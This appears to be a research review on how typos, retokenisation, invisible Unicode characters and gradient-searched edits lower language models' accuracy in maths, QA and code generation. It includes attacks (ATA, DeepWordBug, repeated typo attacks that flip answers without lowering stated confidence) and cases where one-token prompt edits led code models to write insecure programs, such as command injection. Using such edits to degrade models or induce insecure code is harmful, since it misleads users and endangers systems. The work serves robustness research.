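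Many of these cases have a simpler explanation. In a detailed test on Gemma3-4B, 72.2% of the phantom edits replaced a single token with another single token, and Ayoobi and colleagues say most of these were versions of a word with and without a leading space. A bracket directly before a word separates it from the space, so removing the brackets can change the word's normal token. A model that failed to replace the word could then produce a phantom edit by copying the word with its normal token. The experiment also tests how models write words rather than how they read them, and Ayoobi and colleagues leave the test with retokenised inputs to future work.

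### Retokenisation and typos side by side

*Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* directly compares retokenisation with typos in OLMo-2-7B Instruct. It tests the model on many retokenised versions of each question and many versions with typos, with 20% to 100% of the eligible tokens altered, and measures how often the model answers correctly.

Typos did less harm than retokenisation. On HumanEval, the Python benchmark, the model wrote working programs more often from prompts with typos than from retokenised prompts, however many versions of each task it tried. Typos usually did less harm on GSM8K too, and on a variant that asks for a program to solve each problem. The study doesn't rank the two methods on MMLU, where repeated attempts at a four-option question can soon succeed by luck.

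This seems to contradict the results for Llama-3.1-8B, but the two methods didn't alter the prompts to the same degree. The typos were limited to neighbouring-key errors and doubled letters, while retokenisation could cut a selected token into any number of pieces, and the retokenised prompts contained more tokens than those with typos. On HumanEval, the typos appeared only in the written description of the task, while retokenisation could also split the code around it.

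The choice of model matters too, since OLMo-2-7B was the most sensitive of the three that Zheng and colleagues tested. The GSM8K prompts also lacked the markers around the request, which instruction-tuned models may need to cope with unusual tokens. The study therefore shows that heavy splitting can harm this model more than light typos do, but it doesn't show which matters more when both affect the same words equally.

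OLMo-2 could still read the retokenised text. In another test, the model was given a passage in unusual tokens, followed by the same passage in normal ones, and scored on how well it predicted the second copy. Having the first copy raised the typical probability it gave each correct next token from about 8% to about 94%. So a model can extract nearly all the words from split tokens and still do worse at solving problems written in them.

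Splitting also doesn't always lower the score. In the retokenised attempts, OLMo-2 solved some HumanEval tasks that it never solved with the normal tokens and random sampling. The new tokens varied its output, which occasionally led to a correct program.

### Invisible characters and the letter A

In another set of experiments, Zhuo and colleagues kept every original letter in place and added invisible characters between them. They used variation selectors, a set of 256 Unicode characters that normally choose between different forms of the character before them and are invisible on their own. They inserted one, two or three randomly chosen selectors after every visible character and space in a GSM8K problem. A person sees the same text, but the model receives each letter as a separate token followed by noise.

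| Model | None | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 94.4% | 88.5% | 80.0% | 70.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 94.8% | 66.3% | 34.3% | 19.9% |
| Qwen3-30B | 94.1% | 43.4% | 4.7% | 2.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 93.6% | 10.0% | 1.1% | 1.1% |

DeepSeek-Reasoner writes out its reasoning before answering, while the two Qwen models ran with reasoning turned off. With one selector per character, turning reasoning on raised Qwen3-30B's score from 43.4% to 57.5%, but it hardly helped with two or three.

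Qwen3-30B scored 91.4% with plain retokenisation, where every character was a separate token, and 43.4% when each character was also followed by an invisible character. The letters and their order were the same in both cases, so the additional loss came from the invisible characters.

The variety of the noise mattered as well as the amount. At one of the heavier noise levels, Qwen3-30B scored 2.2% when Zhuo and colleagues drew from all 256 selectors and 67.1% when they used only one. A single repeated character is presumably easier for the model to ignore. Longer prompts also made the problem worse. With one selector per character, accuracy fell from 43.4% to 5.2% when a long, irrelevant story that also contained selectors came before the question.

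Then they replaced the invisible characters with a capital A. Accuracy was only 3.2% with one A after each character, surprisingly lower than with two.

Zhuo and colleagues traced this to the tokeniser. The word "cat" becomes "cAaAtA", which a tokeniser might split into "c", "Aa", "At" and "A". The inserted As have merged with the "a" and the "t", so those letters no longer appear as separate tokens. When two As are inserted in a row, they can merge with each other, which probably leaves more of the original letters as separate tokens.

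To test this, they fed the model the same text, including the As, with every character as a separate token. The anomaly disappeared, and one A now did less harm than two. This is retokenisation applied to altered text. The model did better even though the string was unchanged and was split into more tokens.

### More pieces, misleading pieces or lost letters

These experiments suggest three reasons typos may harm a model's performance. A typo may split a word into more tokens, produce tokens that suggest other words, or remove or change letters the model needs.

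Harm rises somewhat with the number of tokens, but in capable models the effect is too small to explain the damage typos do. Zheng and colleagues found that average performance fell as they made the tokenisation finer, and small models lost a lot when every character was a separate token. Qwen3-30B, however, lost less than 3 points even when the text was split into as many tokens as possible. The tests with harmless padding, described in the last section, also showed that a few extra tokens did little harm.

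Zheng and colleagues provide another counterexample. Llama's tokeniser cuts long numbers into groups of three digits from the left, so 8492079913 becomes 849, 207, 991 and 3. They cut from the right, giving 8, 492, 079 and 913. Both versions have four tokens, but accuracy on adding and subtracting ten-digit numbers rose from 36.5% to 70.2%. The groups now matched thousands and millions, so they lined up between the two numbers. Cutting text into single characters also raised accuracy from 68.6% to 82.9% on a test of whether the model can tell what a piece of code does, even though it produced many more tokens.

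The results for digit groups and the letter A both fit the idea that misleading pieces cause the failures, because accuracy changed with the token boundaries in a way that the token count can't explain. The example in which splitting "advanced" into "advance" and "d" led a model to predict the rest of "draft" fits it too. But wrong boundaries can't be enough by themselves, because Qwen3-30B still scored 93.5% when every word was cut at a random place, which must also produce many misleading pieces. Such pieces seem to do most harm when they also contain letters that don't belong to the word, as the merged As did and the pieces of a typo often do.

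The best evidence on whether lost letters do the damage is a comparison between typos and shuffling. Zhuo and colleagues either scrambled a word's letters completely or gave it four typos in a row: a deletion, a substitution, a swap and an insertion. Both edits break the usual tokens, but only shuffling keeps all the letters. They altered only words longer than two letters and without digits, so numbers written in figures stayed intact.

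| Words altered | Qwen3-30B | DeepSeek-Reasoner |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.1% | 94.4% |
| 30%, shuffled | 71.6% | 91.9% |
| 30%, four typos each | 48.2% | 74.8% |
| All, shuffled | 40.7% | 90.4% |
| All, four typos each | 1.1% | 16.0% |

DeepSeek-Reasoner solved nine in ten problems when every eligible word was scrambled, but fewer than one in six when the words had typos. When Zhuo and colleagues applied the four edits separately, deletion did the most harm and insertion, which removes nothing, did the least. They conclude that typos do so much damage because they erase information that the model can't recover from the word itself.

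However, four typos in a five-letter word may leave so little of it that a person couldn't always recover it either. A single typo usually leaves enough letters to identify the word, so the difficulty is then more likely to come from the split tokens. Lost letters also can't explain why invisible characters or a single inserted letter do harm, since these edits remove no letters.

The explanation therefore depends on the model and the edit. In small models, and in base models that have to write fluent text, splitting alone can do serious damage. Larger instruction-tuned models can handle correctly spelled words split in almost any way, and most of the harm from typos seems to come from wrong letters and the misleading pieces they create. How much each of these contributes to the harm from an ordinary one-letter typo is still unknown.

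### An experiment that would separate them

The cleanest test would apply every condition to the same words in the same questions. Take "return" and the typo "retrn", with the invented merge list used earlier:

| Tokenisation | Correct spelling | Typo |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | return | re, t, r, n |
| As many pieces as the typo | re, tu, r, n | re, t, r, n |
| Every letter separate | r, e, t, u, r, n | r, e, t, r, n |

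In the correct-spelling column, the fall in accuracy from the first row to the second shows how much accuracy is lost by having more pieces. In the last row, where no piece can mislead the model, the difference between the two spellings shows the effect of the missing letter. In the typo column, accuracy should rise from the first row to the last if misleading pieces cause the damage, and fall if the number of pieces causes it.

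None of these studies ran all the conditions together. Zhuo and colleagues came closest with the letter A, but their text had an extra letter after every character, which is very different from an ordinary typo. A full test would also need several models, since results could differ between small and large ones.

A second approach is to give the same typos to models that differ only in their tokenisers, like those Altıntaş and colleagues trained. They found that tokenisers which keep whole words together tend to be more vulnerable to typos than those which use smaller pieces. This suggests that segmentation contributes to the harm. A model that reads single bytes would be the most useful comparison, because a typo can't break up its tokens. Any accuracy it still lost would be due to the changed letters.

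## How much accuracy language tasks lose

Published losses range from almost nothing to nearly all of a model's accuracy. Much of this variation comes from how researchers chose and counted their edits, especially whether they searched for damaging typos or placed typos at random.

### Targeted edits

In 2024, Gan and colleagues ran their gradient-based attack, ATA, on four small open models, with one, two, four or eight edits per question. They also tested transfer by giving the questions they had edited against Mistral-7B to five other models. These are the accuracies on GSM8K, the school mathematics benchmark:

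| Model | Attack | Clean | 1 edit | 2 edits | 4 edits | 8 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | Direct | 15.1% | 11.2% | 9.4% | 7.1% | 4.6% |
| Llama2-7B | Direct | 27.3% | 21.8% | 19.7% | 14.7% | 10.6% |
| Mistral-7B | Direct | 43.7% | 38.6% | 35.4% | 27.1% | 19.2% |
| Gemma-7B | Direct | 39.9% | 38.7% | 36.8% | 29.8% | 23.1% |
| Vicuna-13B | Transfer | 33.4% | 32.4% | 30.8% | 26.2% | 24.3% |
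| Vicuna-33B | Transfer | 38.2% | 35.3% | 32.6% | 26.4% | 22.5% |
| Mixtral-8×7B | Transfer | 68.5% | 66.7% | 62.8% | 57.9% | 53.4% |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | Transfer | 72% | 68% | 66% | 62% | 58% |
| GPT-4 | Transfer | 88% | 87% | 86% | 84% | 81% |

The ChatGPT and GPT-4 scores come from 100 questions, which each model answered three times.

One edit lowered Mistral-7B's accuracy by 5 points, and eight edits lowered it by more than half. In the four models that ATA attacked directly, eight edits removed 42% to 70% of the clean score. When typos made for Mistral were given to other models, the relative loss was 22% to 41% in three open models, 19% in ChatGPT and 8% in GPT-4. These models are also larger, so it is unclear how much of the smaller loss is due to their size and how much to the typos being made for another model.

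Mistral-7B lost less on the other two benchmarks. Eight edits lowered its accuracy from 50.0% to 34.6% on BBH, a set of varied reasoning tasks, and from 54.6% to 42.7% on MMLU.

Typos chosen by the search lowered scores much more than random ones. Averaged over the three benchmarks, four random typos lowered Mistral-7B's score from 50.1% to 47.5%, and four targeted ones lowered it to 38.2%. Vicuna-33B fell from 49.8% to 49.2% with random typos and to 40.1% with the typos ATA had found using Mistral-7B. Much of the targeted typos' effect therefore carries over from one model to another.

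Gan and colleagues also used DeepWordBug to edit the instructions instead of the questions. The models lost no more than 0.2 points on either BBH or MMLU, so they could apparently answer the questions without an intact instruction.

The most common edit was inserting a space, as when "jerky" became "jer kg", which also has a wrong letter. Some edits could confuse a person too, such as changing the option "Time-bound" to "Tie-bound" in a question about what an objective should not be.

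With eight edits, GPT-4's error rate on GSM8K rose from 12% to 19%, and a search aimed at GPT-4 itself might have found more harmful typos. Gan and colleagues therefore seem to go too far when they conclude from the GPT-4 results that typos hardly matter to a model that understands text as well as people do.

The edited questions are available as a benchmark, R²ATA, so others can test a model without running the attack. All nine models in the table date from 2024 or earlier. A newer model that does well on R²ATA can handle typos that made Mistral-7B fail, but it might still fail if the attack is run on it directly.

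### Random typos in a tenth of the words

For random edits, the main source is the August 2026 study by Zhu and colleagues. They made one keyboard error or one swap in each selected word. They used 1,000 questions per benchmark and repeated each test with three random samples. With a tenth of the words altered, the GSM8K scores were:

| Model | Clean | Keyboard errors | Swaps | Fillers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
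| Qwen3.5-9B | 84.5% | 70.6% | 56.9% | 84.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 80.4% | 72.9% | 58.6% | 80.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.8% | 51.8% | 42.0% | 70.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 39.7% | 27.6% | 20.1% | 37.8% |

Fillers such as "um" did almost no harm. Even at three times this rate, they never cost a model 5 points on any benchmark.

A high score without typos didn't guarantee a high score with them. Qwen beat Gemma by 4 points on clean problems but fell slightly behind with either kind of typo. With keyboard errors in 30% of the words, Gemma solved 35.1% of the problems and Qwen solved 19.1%.

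### More typos and other tasks

The same study covers BoolQ and two other benchmarks. PIQA asks which of two methods would work for an everyday physical task, and HellaSwag asks for the most plausible of four continuations of a text. These are the average scores of the four models at each perturbation rate:

| Benchmark | Edit | Clean | 5% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | Keyboard | 86% | 81% | 77% | 67% | 56% |
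| BoolQ | Swap | 86% | 82% | 79% | 69% | 62% |
| PIQA | Keyboard | 80% | 71% | 63% | 53% | 49% |
| PIQA | Swap | 80% | 71% | 63% | 54% | 50% |
| HellaSwag | Keyboard | 62% | 51% | 48% | 38% | 29% |
| HellaSwag | Swap | 62% | 53% | 47% | 36% | 30% |
| GSM8K | Keyboard | 69% | 62% | 56% | 38% | 19% |
| GSM8K | Swap | 69% | 55% | 44% | 23% | 11% |

On GSM8K, the damage grows faster than the number of typos. Suppose every typo had the same independent chance of ruining an answer. With keyboard errors in 5% of the words, the models kept 90.3% of their clean score. Six times as many typos should then leave

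0.903⁶ ≈ 0.54

or 54% of the clean score. The models actually kept only 28%. A likely reason is that each new typo also removes some of the context that helped the model understand the others.

Multi-step mathematics, which Zhu and colleagues describe as the most vulnerable task, lost the most accuracy from swaps and, at the highest error rate, from both kinds of typo. But with keyboard errors in a tenth of the words, accuracy fell by 16 points on PIQA, 14 on HellaSwag and 13 on GSM8K, the mathematics benchmark.

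The loss on PIQA looks even worse after correcting for guessing, which scores 50%. The models scored 30 points above that level on clean prompts but only 13 points above it with keyboard errors, so they lost more than half of their advantage over guessing. On GSM8K, where guessing scores almost nothing, they lost 19% with keyboard errors and 35% with swaps. At an edit rate of 30%, the models did no better than guessing on PIQA and only slightly better on HellaSwag.

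Swaps lowered accuracy on GSM8K by 24 points, while keyboard errors lowered it by 13. This fits the earlier finding that swaps in numbers make the most answers wrong. On the other three benchmarks, the two kinds of edits lowered accuracy by similar amounts.

### Larger models and GPT-5.4

Larger models lost less accuracy, but they still lost some. Llama-3.3-70B lost about 1 point to keyboard errors on both GSM8K and BoolQ. Swaps lowered its GSM8K score by 13 points, while its BoolQ score was stable. On harder algebra problems, its accuracy fell from 68% to 62% with keyboard errors, 60% with swaps and 64% with fillers. Each algebra score is based on only 100 questions, so the 4-point drop with fillers may be due to chance.

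In Chinese, the same model's score on elementary mathematics problems fell from 94% to 64% with "keyboard" errors. These errors replaced a character with one of its neighbours in Unicode, the standard numbering of characters. People type Chinese mostly by sound, so a typist wouldn't make this mistake. A human reader might also struggle with the sentence, because the new character is unrelated to the original.

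Zhu and colleagues also tested GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released in 2026, with its reasoning turned off (standard) and set to high (thinking). A tenth of the words had typos:

| Benchmark | Standard: clean | Keyboard | Swaps | Thinking: clean | Keyboard | Swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 88% | 77% | 87% | 89% | 70% | 86% |
| PIQA | 95% | 79% | 88% | 91% | 83% | 90% |
| HellaSwag | 83% | 77% | 86% | 86% | 63% | 78% |
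| GSM8K | 97% | 93% | 82% | 96% | 87% | 73% |
| Average | 90.8% | 81.5% | 85.8% | 90.5% | 75.8% | 81.8% |

Keyboard errors lowered accuracy by an average of 9.3 points in the standard mode and 14.7 in the thinking mode. GPT-4o, an older model, lost 8.0 points. Zhu and colleagues conclude that reasoning increases the loss because the model carries an early misreading through more steps.

The evidence for that is weak. Each score comes from 100 questions, so a score near 80% is uncertain by about 8 points either way. Most of the gap between the modes comes from HellaSwag. Without it, keyboard errors lower scores by an average of 10.3 points in the standard mode and 12.0 in the thinking mode. On PIQA, the thinking mode lost half as much as the standard mode.

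Zhu and colleagues asked GPT-4o to answer GSM8K problems without writing out its working. It scored 42% on the clean problems and 50% on the ones with keyboard errors. Typos are unlikely to have made the problems easier, so the difference probably comes from how much scores vary in such small samples.

### Four typos per word, and shuffled letters

The February 2026 version of the study by Zhuo and colleagues gives a more favourable picture of strong models, although its edits are far heavier. Each selected word either received four typos or had all its letters shuffled. These are some of the GSM8K scores:

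| Model | Clean | Typos in 30% of words | Shuffling in 30% of words | Shuffling in all words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 94.4% | 74.8% | 91.9% | 90.4% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 96.3% | 69.0% | 87.5% | 82.6% |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking | 96.4% | 68.4% | 91.8% | 58.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 94.8% | 50.3% | 85.7% | 71.6% |
| Qwen3-30B, thinking | 95.6% | 61.6% | 81.5% | 38.4% |
| Qwen3-30B | 94.1% | 48.2% | 71.6% | 40.7% |
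| Llama-3.1-70B | 93.6% | 62.5% | 79.8% | 35.8% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 59.0% | 17.2% | 26.5% | 0.8% |

At the 30% rate, typos did more harm than shuffling in every model here. *Tokenization Falling Short* (Chai, Fang and colleagues, 2024) also found that adding, deleting and replacing characters lowered scores more than reordering them did. This held for Llama 3, Mistral and GPT-4 Turbo, on both general knowledge and mathematics.

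Zhuo and colleagues also looked at how Qwen3-30B went wrong. With typos in 30% of the words, it almost always rewrote the problem in clean English before solving it. The rewritten problem contained a mistake in 30% of its responses, and only 4% of those responses reached the right answer, compared with 70% when the rewritten problem was correct.

That is still well below the model's clean score of 94%, even though it had apparently recovered the whole problem. The sorting may partly explain the gap, because Zhuo and colleagues had Qwen3-30B itself judge which rewritten problems were correct. It may have missed some errors, such as a changed relation between two quantities.

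### Why the two studies seem to disagree

The results differ most on GSM8K. Shuffling every letter in 30% of the words lowered DeepSeek-Reasoner's accuracy by less than 3 points, while swapping two characters in 10% of the words lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy by 15 points in standard mode and 23 in thinking mode.

Differences between the models are probably not the main reason. In a rough comparison of two closely related Llama models, Llama-3.3-70B lost 13 points when Zhu and colleagues swapped characters in 10% of the words, and Llama-3.1-70B lost 14 when Zhuo and colleagues shuffled 30% of them, a much heavier edit.

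The choice of words to edit is a better explanation. Zhuo and colleagues edited only words of three or more letters and left numbers written as digits unchanged, while Zhu and colleagues could edit any word, including numbers.

Another experiment by Zhuo and colleagues supports this. When they applied only one kind of typo to each word, no kind lowered accuracy by more than 40%, even with every eligible word altered. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, a single swap in each of 30% of the words lowered Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy from 84.5% to 16.3%. Unprotected numbers probably account for part of the difference between the two studies, though the models and prompts also differed.

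Scoring is unlikely to explain much of the difference between the two studies' results. Both grade only the final number, and the strongest models in each score about 95% on unedited problems. The samples differ more, as Zhuo and colleagues used about 1,300 problems, so chance affects their scores much less than the GPT-5.4 results.

They also reach the opposite conclusion about reasoning. With typos in 30% of the words, thinking raised the score of Qwen3-30B by 13 points and that of Qwen3-235B by 18. But when every word was shuffled, Qwen3-235B scored 14 points lower in thinking mode. The gains with typos were measured on far more problems than GPT-5.4's losses, so the better evidence for mathematics is that reasoning helps a model cope with typos, at least when the numbers are intact.

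### Typing errors in other languages

Most of this research covers English. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces MulTypo, a typo generator for 12 languages. MulTypo uses each language's keyboard layout, puts more typos in longer words, and swaps two letters only if a typist would normally type them with different hands. It doesn't change numbers, whether written as digits or as words. People judged its typos more natural than those of a simpler generator in every language except Arabic.

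They tested 18 open models from the Gemma, Qwen and OLMo families, half of them base models and half instruction-tuned. At a typo rate of 10%, the average relative losses across all tasks were:

| Language | Gemma | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | −2.0% | 5.6% | 3.0% |
| German | 1.5% | 4.0% | 6.4% |
| French | 2.8% | 3.3% | 6.3% |
| Greek | −0.2% | 6.5% | 5.1% |
| Arabic | 9.7% | 5.5% | 6.9% |
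| Hindi | 9.4% | 10.0% | 8.6% |
| Russian | 11.9% | 4.7% | 15.8% |
| Bengali | 10.6% | 17.5% | 5.9% |

A negative value means that the score rose.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that models are more robust in languages that have plenty of training data and use the Latin alphabet. Greek doesn't fit this well, since it uses a different alphabet but lost about as little accuracy as German and French. Some of the differences between languages may come from the tasks, because not every benchmark covers every language.

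Larger models usually lost less. Among the instruction-tuned models, the relative loss fell from 9.9% in the smallest Gemma to 3.7% in the largest, and from 9.5% to 4.3% in OLMo. In Qwen it was 5.7% for both the smallest and the largest, and 8.2% for the middle one. Instruction tuning raised scores on clean text, but neither it nor more worked examples in the prompt reduced the losses.

As in English, the effect of typos depended on the task. At a typo rate of 10%, the Qwen models' scores hardly changed on a test of whether one sentence follows from another. On mathematics problems, their accuracy fell from about 40% to about 27% at a typo rate of 70%. Scores also fell on much harder problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, with the largest drops in Russian and Bengali.

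### Wrong answers with high confidence

Tests by Obadinma and Zhu suggest that users can't count on a drop in a model's confidence to warn them that it has misread a question. In one attack, they repeatedly added random typos to a question to lower the confidence the model stated with its answer. This attack falls between random and targeted editing, because it doesn't rank words but does make many attempts.

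On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the attack changed 73.0% of Llama-3-8B's originally correct answers, but the model's average stated confidence fell only from 87.1% to 80.8%. The attack changed a third of GPT-3.5's correct answers, and that model's stated confidence was even less informative, falling only from 94.4% to 93.4%.

The attack lowered Llama's confidence on only 25.5% of the questions, by about 25 points each. Since it changed the answers to more than 70% of the questions, nearly half of all questions must have received a new answer without any drop in confidence.

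An attack that makes more than 20 attempts per question will change more answers than a single careless typo would. The results also depend on how the model is asked to state its confidence. When Obadinma and Zhu asked Llama to break its answer into steps and give a confidence for each, its average confidence on clean questions was only 61.0%, and the same attack changed just 8.8% of the right answers.

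### Why the scores can't be ranked

The studies count edits in different units. Take a 50-word problem in which 40 words consist only of letters and have more than two of them:

| Study | Setting | Edits to the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Gan and colleagues | 4 edits | 4, on words chosen by gradient |
| Zhu and colleagues | 10% of words | 5, possibly in numbers |
| Zhao and colleagues | Typo rate of 10% | 5, none in numbers |
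| Zhuo and colleagues | 30% of eligible words | 48, in 12 words |

Chai and colleagues give each short run of characters a 30% chance of being altered. Zhuo and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues each define the rate differently, so a 30% rate means something different in each of the three studies.

Typos at the same rate can reduce accuracy by very different amounts, depending on their source. Zhao and colleagues gave Gemma-3-4B mathematics problems in four languages with typos from three sources: MulTypo, a collection of real Wikipedia corrections, and a simple generator that ignores the keyboard. At a rate of 10%, the model scored 53.8%, 53.3% and 46.9% respectively. At 70%, it scored 38.8%, 16.4% and 12.0%, a spread of nearly 27 points.

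Random edits can appear more harmful than targeted ones when losses are compared across studies that allow different edits. Four edits chosen by ATA lowered Mistral-7B's accuracy on GSM8K by 16.6 points. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, random swaps in a tenth of the words, about four or five per problem, lowered the accuracy of a slightly later version by 19.6 points. The larger loss doesn't make random swapping a better attack than a gradient search, because ATA's list of allowed typos contains no swaps, and the swaps could change numbers in the problems.

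Results can also differ widely within a single study. In the two experiments by Zhu and colleagues described earlier, keyboard errors lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on GSM8K by 5 and 18 points. In their third experiment, which used the same error rate on another sample of problems, accuracy fell by 38 points.

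## How much code generation suffers when the written task is edited

Researchers can measure the effect of editing a coding prompt by checking whether the model's code passes its tests. Most of the edits in these studies change the function's name or the description of what it should do.

### The parts of a coding prompt

This invented prompt has the same form as the tasks in HumanEval, the Python benchmark:

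```python
def count_vowels(text):
    """Return how many vowels the text contains.
    Count capital letters too.

    >>> count_vowels("Audio")
    4
    """
```

The model has to write the rest of the function. The text between the triple quotation marks, called a docstring, describes the task and gives a worked example. Some parts of the prompt can contain a typo without changing the task, but others can't:

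| Part | Edit | Same task? |
|---|---|---|
| Function name | count_vowels → count_vowles | Yes, if the tests call the new name |
| Description | "vowels" → "vowles" | Yes |
| Requirement | "capital" → "captial" | Yes |
| Requirement | Delete the second sentence | No, the rule on capitals is gone |
| Worked example | "Audio" → "Audo" | No, the answer 4 is now wrong |
| Python keyword | def → edf | No, this isn't valid Python |

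Some "clean" prompts already contain typos. *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness* (Akli, Cordy and colleagues, 2026) uses a HumanEval task as an example. The original task spells "delimiter" as "delimeter", and the paper's version with added typos spells it "delimter".

### What tests show and what they miss

A test calls the function with a known input and compares the result with the right answer, so nobody has to judge whether two differently written programs mean the same thing. But tests only catch errors on the inputs they include.

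*A Multi-Language Perspective on the Robustness of LLM Code Generation* (Rabbi, Ding and Yang, 2025) describes an incorrect model-written Java program that passed the original tests. The task was to return the distinct elements of a list in sorted order. The program never sorted them, but the set it used happened to return the numbers in those tests in the right order. It failed on a list of negative numbers. The usual tests number about seven per problem, so Rabbi and colleagues translated a stricter set with more than 700 per problem. Under the stricter tests, scores fell on both original and edited prompts, but the relative loss from editing stayed about the same. Weak tests therefore seem to exaggerate how good a model is more than they distort the effect of an edit.

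Ordinary tests also miss insecure code. To catch it, Sternfeld and colleagues used a benchmark called CWEval, which gives every task one set of tests for function and another for security. These are the results on unedited prompts in two of its five languages:

| Model | C: works | C: works and is secure | Python: works | Python: works and is secure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-70B | 15.0% | 10.0% | 76.0% | 40.0% |
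| DeepSeek-Coder-33B | 50.0% | 21.7% | 82.7% | 38.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 61.7% | 33.3% | 88.0% | 56.0% |

More than half of the working Python programs that DeepSeek-Coder wrote from unedited prompts were insecure. In a study that used only functional tests, all of them would count as successes.

### Eighteen changes to every token

Sternfeld and colleagues edited the CWEval prompts in C, C++, Go, JavaScript and Python one token at a time, changing every token in 18 ways. Six of the changes replaced one character with a random letter, six replaced three characters, and six replaced the whole token with one that the model represents similarly. An average Python prompt has 118 tokens under DeepSeek-Coder's tokeniser, so a single task has 2,124 edited versions.

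Edits changed the outcome for a large share of the tasks and did more harm than good, especially in CodeLlama and DeepSeek-Coder. Qwen3-Coder's performance fell the least. The edits changed whether the program worked more often than they changed its security alone, as one would expect, because a security-only change requires the program to keep working while it loses a safeguard.

Python and Go differed unexpectedly. Edits affected many tasks in Python but few in Go, yet the fraction of edits that made a difference to each affected task was small in Python and large in Go.

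The main analysis counts a task as affected if at least 10 of 2,124 edits, or about 0.5%, changed its outcome, so these results don't mean that a typical typo breaks a program. With the threshold at 50 edits, far fewer tasks showed a change in security.

In the "otherwiseV" example from the start of the report, the edit changed the 26th of 102 tokens, and the same word appeared again, correctly spelled, near the end of the prompt. The new program checked that the archive and destination folder existed, but it did not check where the unpacked files would go.

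A three-letter edit had a similar effect on Qwen3-Coder, which was asked to write a C++ function that lists the contents of a folder chosen by the user. Given the original description, the model wrote a program that passed the folder's name to the listing command as a separate argument. When "path" was changed to "LotY" in the description, the model's program instead pasted the name into a line of text for the system to execute, so a user could add a second command to the name and the computer would run it.

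Both programs came from models on their most predictable setting. Sternfeld and colleagues also generated ten programs for each prompt on a more random setting, and counted an edit only if the number of passes changed by more than chance would explain. In every combination of model and language, some tasks still had such edits. This is much better evidence than a single changed answer, because it allows for the normal variation in what a model writes.

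gpt-oss-120B tended to be more vulnerable to the edits than Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, a model one-fortieth its size. However, the smaller model wrote fewer secure programs before the edits, so it had fewer to lose and the comparison isn't quite fair.

### What this means for important tokens

A leave-one-out ranking gives each word a single score, which assumes that importance depends only on the word. If that were true, most of the 18 changes to an important token would alter the result, and hardly any of the changes to an unimportant one would.

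Sternfeld and colleagues found some positions where at least 70% of the changes flipped the outcome. These were mostly parameter names and the values in worked examples. In one C task, changing the example values made Qwen3-Coder leave out a check on the characters in a web address. But at most of the positions that mattered, only a few of the 18 changes had any effect, so the outcome depended on the exact change. Ranking positions by deletion would probably find the first kind but could easily miss the second.

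Some of the harm from edits at the most sensitive positions may occur because the task no longer makes sense. An edit to a worked example can make the prompt contradict itself, as "Audo" does in the vowel task. Similarly, swapping a digit turns an arithmetic problem into a different one.

It is also unclear whether "otherwise" was important. If each edit had only a 0.5% chance of changing the outcome, about 11 of the 2,124 edits to a task would change it, whichever words they altered. The effects cluster at certain positions, so chance isn't the full explanation, but it could still account for any single one. A better test would be to misspell "otherwise" in a hundred new ways and compare the results with a hundred misspellings of a neighbouring word.

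Edits in the middle of the prompt did the most harm on average, and those near the end did less. An attacker could use this pattern to guess where to edit without querying the model, although it may only reflect where these prompts state their requirements.

The three kinds of change had similar effects. Inserting a random letter in the middle of a word usually fragments it, while replacing a whole token with a similar one usually shouldn't. If fragmentation were the main cause of the harm, the one-character edits should have done clearly more damage. However, a replacement word can change the meaning of the prompt more than a typo does, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of fragmentation.

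Some of the damage seems to be determined before the model writes any code. Sternfeld and colleagues trained small classifiers to predict, from the model's internal values at the last token of the prompt, whether the program would both work and be secure. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the classifiers scored 0.753 for weaknesses caused by a missing input check and 0.674 for those caused by one bad setting, such as a weak encryption method. They attribute the difference to when each choice is made. A check changes the shape of the whole function, so it has to be determined early, whereas a setting is chosen only when the model reaches that line. That would fit the "otherwiseV" case, in which an entire check disappeared.

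### Typos in names and descriptions

The security study built on earlier work that measured only whether programs still ran correctly. The best-known test suite is ReCode, which Wang and colleagues published in 2023 and used to test three early code-writing models, CodeGen, InCoder and GPT-J. It contains around 30 kinds of edit to function names, docstrings, layout and the code supplied with a prompt. For each kind of edit, ReCode makes several versions of a prompt and counts the task as solved only if the model succeeds on all of them. NLPerturbator, by Chen and colleagues, took its 18 categories of edit from a survey of software practitioners. They range from keyboard typos and extra spaces to rewritten sentences, and the largest loss on HumanEval for any category was 21.2%.

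Liu, Foundjem and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attack Classification and Robustness Testing for Large Language Models for Code*, reran ReCode's edits and added six attacks from a toolkit called OpenAttack, including DeepWordBug. Most of their models are old. GPT-J dates from 2021, CodeGen and InCoder from 2022, and the newest, Llama-3-8B, from 2024. These are Llama-3-8B's relative losses when they edited the task description, on HumanEval and on MBPP, a set of 974 short Python tasks:

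| Edit | Level | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typos ("Frol" for "From") | Character | 5.3% | 4.6% |
| Swapped letters | Character | 0.0% | 2.4% |
| Added or missing spaces | Character | 7.4% | 1.0% |
| Random capitals | Character | 16.8% | 4.8% |
| DeepWordBug | Character | 3.2% | 44.0% |
| Synonyms added | Word | 12.6% | 3.9% |
| Words replaced with synonyms | Word | 16.8% | 7.9% |
| PWWS, an attack that replaces words | Word | 1.1% | 45.4% |

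Ordinary typos lower this model's performance by about 5%. In the arithmetic tests by Zhu and colleagues, keyboard errors in a tenth of the words lowered the performance of the closely related Llama-3.1-8B by about 26%. The edit rates may differ, but coding prompts are also more redundant, since the function name and the worked example often repeat information in the description.

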